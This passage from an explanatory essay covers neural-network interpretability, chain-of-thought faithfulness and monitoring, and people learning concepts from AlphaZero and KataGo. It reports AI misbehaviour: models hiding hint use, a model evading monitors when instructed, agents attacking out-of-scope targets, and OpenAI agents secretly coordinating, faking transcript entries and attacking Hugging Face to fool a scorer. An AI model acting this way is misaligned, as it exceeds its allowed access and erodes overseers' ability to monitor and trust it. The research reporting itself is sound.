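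Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls *recursive generalization*. A neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect others, each related to the last. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. Recursive generalization predicts that neurons group related concepts, unlike superposition, which predicts that they group unrelated ones because those rarely interfere with each other.

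*I Can See Everything*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The figures are percentages of "poles", the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation, each of which may have its own meaning. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, but left the details to a technical paper that had not yet appeared.

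This percentage is far higher than the one from 2023, when Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but the two figures measure different things in different models. In the 2023 project, one AI model wrote a description of each neuron, and a model then had to predict from that description how strongly the neuron would respond to particular words. A neuron with one main meaning can still fail this test if the description is vague or the neuron often responds weakly to something else. Hindustan Times gives a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is only about four percentage points, so the main dispute is over what counts as one meaning.

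Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on both of the studies that found autoencoders disappointing, thinks that Cammarata's standard is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. He called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. Other research also suggests a messier picture:

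- *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from only a few neurons, or even one. Early layers seemed to spread concepts over combinations of neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to a single concept.
- Haider (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, linked concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation. Altering only the relevant range did much less damage to other abilities than silencing the whole neuron, as one would expect if weak and strong activations do different jobs.

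Nanda's deeper objection is that people could know what each neuron mainly does and still miss what the neurons do together. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Small gaps could also compound. If each label captures 90% of a neuron's effect, a computation passes through ten neurons in a row, and the omissions multiply, the labels would account for only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the whole. Cammarata expects the opposite, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Both effects are possible, and researchers could test which is larger by using the labels to predict how a model will respond when they change several neurons at once.

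Cammarata calls his essay, which has not been peer reviewed, a working hypothesis, and he calls the audit of Qwen preliminary. An anonymous OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, welcomed it warmly but wrote in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata "may well not be right", or may be right about neurons and wrong about the implications. The V-shape example is persuasive because anyone can check it against new images. It shows at least that experts can mistake their own failure of imagination for disorder in a network, which is a good reason to distrust claims that a network is incomprehensible in principle. No one has yet shown whether nine-tenths of a language model is equally orderly.

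### What share of a model anyone has explained

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a frontier model's computation people can explain. The published percentages measure other things, such as the share of prompts that yielded some insight or the share of neurons that had a main function, and nobody can combine them into a total.

Researchers can come closest to measuring this directly by replacing a model's neurons with the transcoder and seeing how much still works. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small 18-layer model, and the substitute chose the same next word or fragment as the original in 50% of cases. They deliberately made the test hard by leaving out passages on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. But the test measures only how well the features reproduce the model, and people would still have to work out what the features mean.

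*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports a similar measure for diagrams of two prompts about capital cities, which were among the simplest and most studied prompts in the field. The average "replacement" score was 0.53, so about half of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passed through features. The rest passed through the corrections that nobody can interpret.

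To measure convincingly how much of a frontier model they can explain, researchers would have to write explanations for its parts, build a substitute that used only those explanations, and test how many of the original's abilities it kept. The result would probably vary a great deal between tasks. Chris Olah, quoted by Ball, has suggested that a large fraction of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". So far no measurement supports either Olah's worry or Cammarata's optimism.

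### Whether explanations written by AI count

If a person needs several hours to analyze a single prompt, other AI systems will have to do most of the work of explaining a large model thoroughly. Researchers already use them widely for this. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses several AI agents to sort the texts that activate a neuron by meaning and describe each group. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, warn that automatic labels often come only from reading such texts, and that nobody has confirmed them by changing the feature and observing the effect. Their method gives the model prompts that vary one concept at a time and groups features by how they respond.

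Whether this amounts to human understanding depends on what people do with the explanations. Suppose an AI system proposed that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, and a researcher used this idea to correctly predict that the neuron would respond to a pool table. She would understand the neuron as well as if she had thought of the idea herself. The origin of an explanation matters only if it makes errors more likely, as it might if the AI system were careless or had a hidden aim.

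Reading 30 million labels at one minute each would take a person 57 years without sleep. Specialists could divide the work and understand the model collectively, but only if every piece had someone who understood it. If one AI system writes the labels, another combines them and a third reports that the model is safe, without anyone reading the labels, people may have good reason to trust the result, but they don't know the mechanism.

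If a researcher tests 500 of the 30 million labels at random and finds 450 correct, she can be fairly confident that about 90% of all the labels are right. But about three million are still wrong, and she doesn't know which. Before relying on a label that matters for safety, she would have to test that feature by changing it and seeing what the model does.

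## What a system's stated reasoning and behaviour reveal

People who cannot read a network's weights can still read what the system writes and watch what it does. This is the only evidence most users and regulators have, and AI companies also rely on it heavily because reading the weights is so slow. How much they can learn from it depends on whether a system's account of its reasoning matches what produced its answer, and on whether its past behaviour predicts what it will do next.

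### Why a chain of thought can be informative

Many current models write out some working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for reaching a correct final answer and makes whatever working led there more likely. If developers reward only the answer, training puts much less pressure on the working to look good.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why writing out the working can also be necessary. Inside most language models, information travels only from the first layer to the last, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes something down and then reads it. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem needs 1,000 steps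 that each depend on the one before. The network would have to go through its layers ten times, writing something after each pass. The text serves as working memory, like the figures someone jots down during a long multiplication.

Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to, and this can expose misbehaviour too. Korbak and colleagues give examples in which a model about to misbehave wrote "Let's hack" or explained that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. But monitors can depend on this less than on reasoning that a model has to write out. A model would probably have to write a lot to plan the sabotage of a company over several weeks, but it might decide to give one wrong answer without writing any reasoning.

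Even when a model has to write out reasoning to complete a task, people may not be able to follow it. A model could in principle use words with meanings people don't know, or write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human text, but they say this depends on today's training methods and isn't guaranteed to last.

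### Experiments with planted hints

*Faithfulness* is how far a model's stated reasoning matches what produced its answer. The best-known test of it is an April 2025 paper from Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer C.
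3. Pick out the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Since only the hint had changed, it probably caused the switch, whatever explanation the model gave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but usually mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

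Rates like these vary widely between reasoning models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for one of ByteDance's models to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also depended on the hint, and was about 54% when the models followed a user's opinion. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answer misses most of them.

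Measured rates also depend on how researchers score the answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Another study put R1's rate at 39%, presumably because the cues and the scoring differed. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

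The hint test may also reject faithful explanations. Exame describes a 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. If a student hears that the answer is C, finds a valid argument for C and gives only that argument, she has left something out, but the argument may still be part of why she settled on C. Failing to mention a hint is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than inventing a false argument.

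Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' responses to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and justify each answer differently. Each explanation could look reasonable on its own, and only comparing them would reveal that something else had influenced the answers. Claude's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 was also unfaithful, even without a hint.

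A chain of thought is poor evidence that a factor didn't influence a model's answer, because a factor the model doesn't mention may still have decided the answer. But when a model writes that it is relying on a hint and then gives the hinted answer, readers have fairly good reason to believe that it used the hint.

### Readable enough to monitor

A safety team mainly needs to catch serious misbehaviour, which may not require a model's stated reasoning to be completely faithful. Researchers call the extent to which the team can do this *monitorability*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of it, *legibility* (whether a reader can follow the text) and *coverage* (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). If a model leaves out half its arithmetic but writes "let's sabotage the test", its stated reasoning is partly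 unfaithful, but the planned sabotage is easy to catch. Reasoning written out in full in a private code has good coverage but is illegible to a human reader.

Korbak and colleagues warned that the ability to monitor models by reading their chains of thought might not last. Reinforcement learning rewards text that helps a model reach the right answer, whether or not people can read it, so more of this training could make the text drift from ordinary English. If developers instead reward chains of thought for looking safe, models may learn to write safe-looking text without reasoning any differently. Some researchers are also developing architectures that carry long calculations forward as lists of numbers, and models built this way might not need to write out any reasoning.

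The vocabulary in AI systems' reasoning has already drifted somewhat. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning from the OpenAI model o3 in which familiar words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "vantage" appeared in odd places and were hard to interpret. More examples appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Three outside researchers examined the records of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents' reasoning was clipped, as in "Need decide … Team asks test", and they had developed their own slang. An agent was "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer to its task in a way that might disqualify it. The researchers worked out that term from context, but they never discovered what one agent meant by binding "the forge".

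This is still recognisably English, and people write notes to themselves in much the same style. But it takes more effort to read, and a reader who lacks the context can easily misread it. So far the drift has made chains of thought harder to understand, but it doesn't show that models reason in a language nobody could learn.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, defines the decline as a decrease in how much "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" its chain of thought contains, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The card calls the decrease "substantial", and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that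 it appeared across most output lengths. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 warning that monitorability was fragile.

*Controllability* is how well a model can change its written reasoning when told to. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 word fragments long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. High controllability makes a model harder to monitor, because its written reasoning may reflect whatever the situation rewards. The text is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer if the model can't change it even when it tries.

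OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded detection when instructed to. It also reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, just as a person can become both more honest and harder to read. But reasoning that is harder to monitor makes the improvement in alignment a little harder to verify, because some of the evidence for good behaviour comes from reading that reasoning.

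OpenAI expects the decline to extend beyond one model. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined controllability and how well models can reason without writing anything. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain architectures, were better at reasoning silently. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. These results threaten both reasons for optimism in the 2025 paper, because a model that can do more reasoning silently has less *need* to write it down, and a model with more control may have less of a *habit* of doing so. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

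Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when reading its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict. They tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not been altered in this way. It does not guarantee faithfulness, though. If a chain of thought includes "I choose C because of the second paragraph", a reader can predict the answer perfectly, even if the real reason was a hint in the first paragraph.

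### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Observing a model's behaviour avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but that behaviour can be hard to predict. Scaling laws let developers forecast a model's average performance quite well. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as computing power grows, and each tenfold increase often removes a roughly constant share of the loss that training can still remove. If that share is 10%, two tenfold increases reduce the removable loss from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81.

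The curve is smooth partly because it averages over an enormous number of predictions. Suppose multiplication matters for only one word fragment in a million, and learning to multiply reduces the loss on those fragments from 5 to 0. The average loss would fall by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph, even though the model had learned to multiply.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many cases of what they called *emergent abilities*, which were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Accuracy on some tasks stayed close to guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the answer, steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden breakthrough on the whole task:

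| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Later work supported Schaeffer and colleagues' point about scoring, but some abilities still emerged in ways that were hard to predict. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scored with smoother measures. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that they could sometimes predict an ability by giving smaller models extra training on the task, but only for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power. Smoother scores also don't help someone who only cares whether the whole task succeeds. If a hacking attempt takes 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% means the whole attempt will succeed regularly instead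 of occasionally.

Models' ability to control their chains of thought is a recent example. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* called the low scores of existing models reassuring. Six months later OpenAI reported a score of 60.9% for Astra. Anyone measuring this ability in each new model could have seen it rising, but such a quick rise would have been hard to predict from a general measure of performance.

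### When a model recognises a test

Developers also test a model before release to learn how it will behave, not just what it can do. They assume that it will behave in much the same way in real situations. That assumption is weaker if the model can distinguish tests from real situations.

In a November 2026 study reported by Exame, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real uses of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models wrote this much more often in the test than in real use, but they did not reliably distinguish the two.

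This can mislead developers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 70% of tests and 10% of real tasks, it misbehaves in 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% of tests but in 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of real tasks. The model would misbehave three times as often in real tasks as in tests, and running more tests would make the developers more confident in the wrong figure.

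The developers could correct for this by counting only the tests in which the model expressed no suspicion. It would misbehave in 5% of those, and they could work out the real figure from that. But this works only if the model writes down its suspicions, and the hint experiments show that models often leave out things that affect their answers. Evidence from inside the model could help, such as the words "fake" and "fictional" that Anthropic's researchers detected in one model during safety tests. Developers can also make tests more like ordinary work, or check how the model behaves in real use, though misbehaviour there can cause real harm.

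A model's behaviour can change with its instructions, as well as when it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated networks and found that it often attacked targets outside its assignment, even though it acknowledged the limits in its written reasoning. It did this much less often when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds, Financial Express reports. A test with one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will act under slightly different ones.

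### What METR reconstructed from the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much people can learn about AI systems from their words and behaviour alone. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work separately.

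One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in a software store that other agents also used, and that they could see the folders' names. It created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents replied in the same way, and within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages. About 1,200 agents eventually sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

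Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and chains of thought. They used AI agents to search the transcripts and checked selected passages themselves. They also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, which convinced them that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Many transcripts were incomplete, so the dataset recorded only a little over 90% of what agents did there.

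Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The natural guess was that they wanted to steal the answers, but their messages showed that they could already calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, with many interested in both.

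The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so as far as METR could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI scored the test but had not read the agents' reasoning would have found the attack baffling. It makes sense only if the agents falsely believed the check existed, where "believed" means only that they repeatedly wrote this and acted on it.

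Chains of thought can be unfaithful, so METR's account is more convincing where the agents' actions match their words. Agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and some then ran experiments that helped the group but were likely to end their own chances of passing. One with a large remaining budget wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Running such experiments is stronger evidence of a cooperative tendency than a friendly message would be. The agents also knew they were being tested and behaved badly anyway, which complicates the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. Recognising a test may improve a model's behaviour only in the respects it expects to be scored on.

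The reconstruction has gaps. The AI agents that helped with the analysis made mistakes, some of which the investigators noticed only later, and they tended to side with the agents they were reading about. They were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. Around 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although the ones METR found were small and obvious. Agents often seemed to understand messages that lacked the context a person would need, which illustrates Horvitz and West's concern about agents that people struggle to interpret. Even so, the investigators could follow most of what happened.

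### Why the attack was easier to explain than to predict

Nobody seems to have forecast the attack in anything like this form. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, knew about the attack when she started but still misunderstood it. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she had misjudged, including the number of agents, their goal and their willingness to make sacrifices for one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Platformer, wrote that readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as a story.

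Some of it was predictable, however. OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since at least May. In late June one gained administrator access to the software store, and on 4 July the agents' activity there caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed the flaw that had allowed administrator access and wiped the old messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. Someone who knew this history could reasonably have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would look for ways to cheat and to contact one another, but not that a particular agent would find working Hugging Face passwords on the internet on 10 July, or that hundreds of others would abandon their projects to join in.

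The number of agents made prediction harder. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A developer who tested 1,000 agents one at a time would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. But if she launched 20,000 at once, the chance that at least one would start a board would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. Once one agent has started a board, the others only have to find it. Rare behaviour by one agent can therefore become common behaviour in a group, and tests on single agents will not reveal this.

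The investigators had an easier problem than predicting what 1,200 agents might do. They only had to find out which of a few explanations fitted what the agents had done, and the agents had left an unusually full written record. The record contained details that nobody would have predicted from a simple theory of the agents' goals. During the hacking, one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent obeyed.

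An explanation that fits past events can still be wrong, so it needs to be tested with a prediction. If METR is right about the scorer, agents that know it checks only the flag should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not test this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. The investigation also did not cover how training produced agents so ready to cheat and cooperate. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had received some training in working together, which may be part of the explanation. METR's account gives the reasons the agents wrote down and mostly acted on, but it does not explain what happened inside the network or why training led the agents to act on those reasons.

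## Whether people can learn the concepts a superhuman system uses

A person may work out why an AI system acted as it did and still be unable to use its ideas. Chess and Go provide a fairly direct test of whether people can learn such ideas, because programs have beaten the best human players at both games for years and researchers can score a person's moves before and after she studies a program's play.

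### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations, even though it never saw a human game. This is probably because certain things, such as a safe king, help any player win, whether human or machine.

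Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They had some reason to expect them. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in about 5% more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone to solve a task, and assumed that it corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. Their procedure was roughly this:

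1. Take positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. The right move probably depends on something the program learned late in its training.
2. Record the network's activations along the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, and along lines that it considered and rejected.
3. Find weights that give the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step, using as few activations as possible.
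4. Keep the concept only if a weaker network can learn it from examples.
5. Keep it only if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

If *z*ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves and *v* is the list of weights, the third step requires that

*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) > *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected) for every *t*

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of (5, 2, 4) and then (6, 1, 4) along the preferred line, and (3, 2, 4) and then (2, 3, 5) along a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on the others would meet the condition. The first activation might then represent something the plan increases, such as control of space. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

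The weaker network in step 4 was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For step 5, they measured how accurately they could rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

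The other 983 were not necessarily too difficult for people to understand, since many candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position. But because the researchers chose teachable concepts, success with them could show only that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts. It could not settle whether Deutsch is right that no concepts are cognitively closed to us.

### Teaching four grandmasters

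The researchers tried to teach 13 of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each player attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

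| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changed scores was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of eight or more rising would be about 5%. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they describe the study as only a proof of concept.

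In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could then give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six between them, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. A club player can follow this explanation but would probably never have found the plan. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

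Something other than the concepts may have raised the scores. The researchers compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but had no comparison group of grandmasters. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who look for such moves anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, because the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only about a dozen at each stage.

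It is also hard to say exactly what the players learned. The method produces weights and example positions, not a written description, and the researchers admit that it is not clear what the bishop puzzle has in common with another puzzle on the same concept. One grandmaster sensibly explained that a particular queen move was useful because it stopped a knight from advancing, protected a pawn and prepared for a later pawn move. So the players could follow individual plans in ordinary chess terms, but nobody could state the concept that supposedly connected them. People often learn from examples, as children do when learning to recognise sarcasm. But without a description, it is hard to tell whether two players have learned the same thing, and hard for either of them to teach it to a third.

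Chess players also pick up individual ideas from programs outside such experiments. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen reportedly improved after studying AlphaZero's games and adopted ideas such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board. Delo's *Ko umetna inteligenca postane znanstvenik* says that he did this without reconstructing the logic behind them. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* says that grandmasters study chess engines extensively and are stronger than any earlier generation, but that the best engines often play in a way "too far past the human frontier" for anyone to understand fully.

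### Move 37 and human Go since AlphaGo

The most famous idea that people learned from a machine comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned to avoid this because it usually gives the opponent too much territory along the side. AlphaGo gained influence over the centre in return, and won the game.

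Schut and colleagues give the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had, and players still discuss it. But Go players already had words for everything in this explanation, including territory and influence. They misjudged how much each was worth in that position. The bishop's detour is similar, since chess players already knew about weakened kings and queen sacrifices. In both cases, the machine used only concepts that people could form.

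It takes many moves to show whether Go players in general have learned from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and they made more moves that nobody had played before. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with traditional strategies and explore.

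The study cannot fully separate understanding from imitation. A program scores the moves, so a professional who memorises the openings it rates highly will score better whether or not she knows why they work. Even a move that no human has played before may be one she got from a program before the game. But Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so most games soon depart from anything a player has prepared. If she still makes better moves after that, she has presumably learned something more general.

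### A superhuman program that people can beat

KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, and it played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had needed. The new program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

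The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It does this by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often does not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy by studying records of the adversary's games. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. This is another case of a person learning an idea from a machine, and the idea is much easier to put into words than AlphaZero's chess concepts. It also complicates Vingean uncertainty, because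 someone who could not predict KataGo's moves but was sure it would win, since it played better than any human, would have been wrong about the result.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary lost all 50 of its games against one of the resulting networks. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network, even though KataGo searched more positions in those games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes attacks on later versions, including one in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones, and a human expert could carry out these attacks as well.

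A program can therefore be superhuman at a game overall and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. But people found this weakness only with the help of another program. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. People may need another machine to find a superhuman system's faults, even if they can easily understand those faults once they see them.

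### From board games to physics

According to detektor.fm's *Forschung mit KI*, Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen who started writing AI programs for physics in 2014, distinguishes three roles for AI in science: as an instrument like a microscope, as a source of inspiration, and as an agent that itself understands. People still do the understanding in the first two roles, but they might not in the third.

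Krenn expects computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He considers this completely unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. According to 72news.ru's summary of an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, he regards this future as dystopian but avoidable. He proposes developing tools that break a baffling solution into manageable pieces, and he thinks neural networks themselves might do this.

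Breaking a design into pieces helps people understand it only if the pieces make sense separately. Suppose a program designs an experiment with 40 mirrors, crystals and detectors, and nobody knows why it works. If the components form eight groups of five that each do one thing, such as splitting a beam or filtering out noise, a physicist can learn what each group does and then how the eight fit together. But if the experiment depends on a delicate balance among all 40, she might know what every component does and still not see why it works.

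Physicists could still test a solution they did not understand. A theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models argues in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that observation, not mathematical consistency, decides whether a theory describes our universe. For example, general relativity predicted that the sun would bend starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate, and astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919. Someone who could not follow Einstein's mathematics could still have compared the two predictions with the measurement. A theory that nobody understood could pass the same kind of test and be very useful, but it would not give Krenn the understanding he wants from physics.

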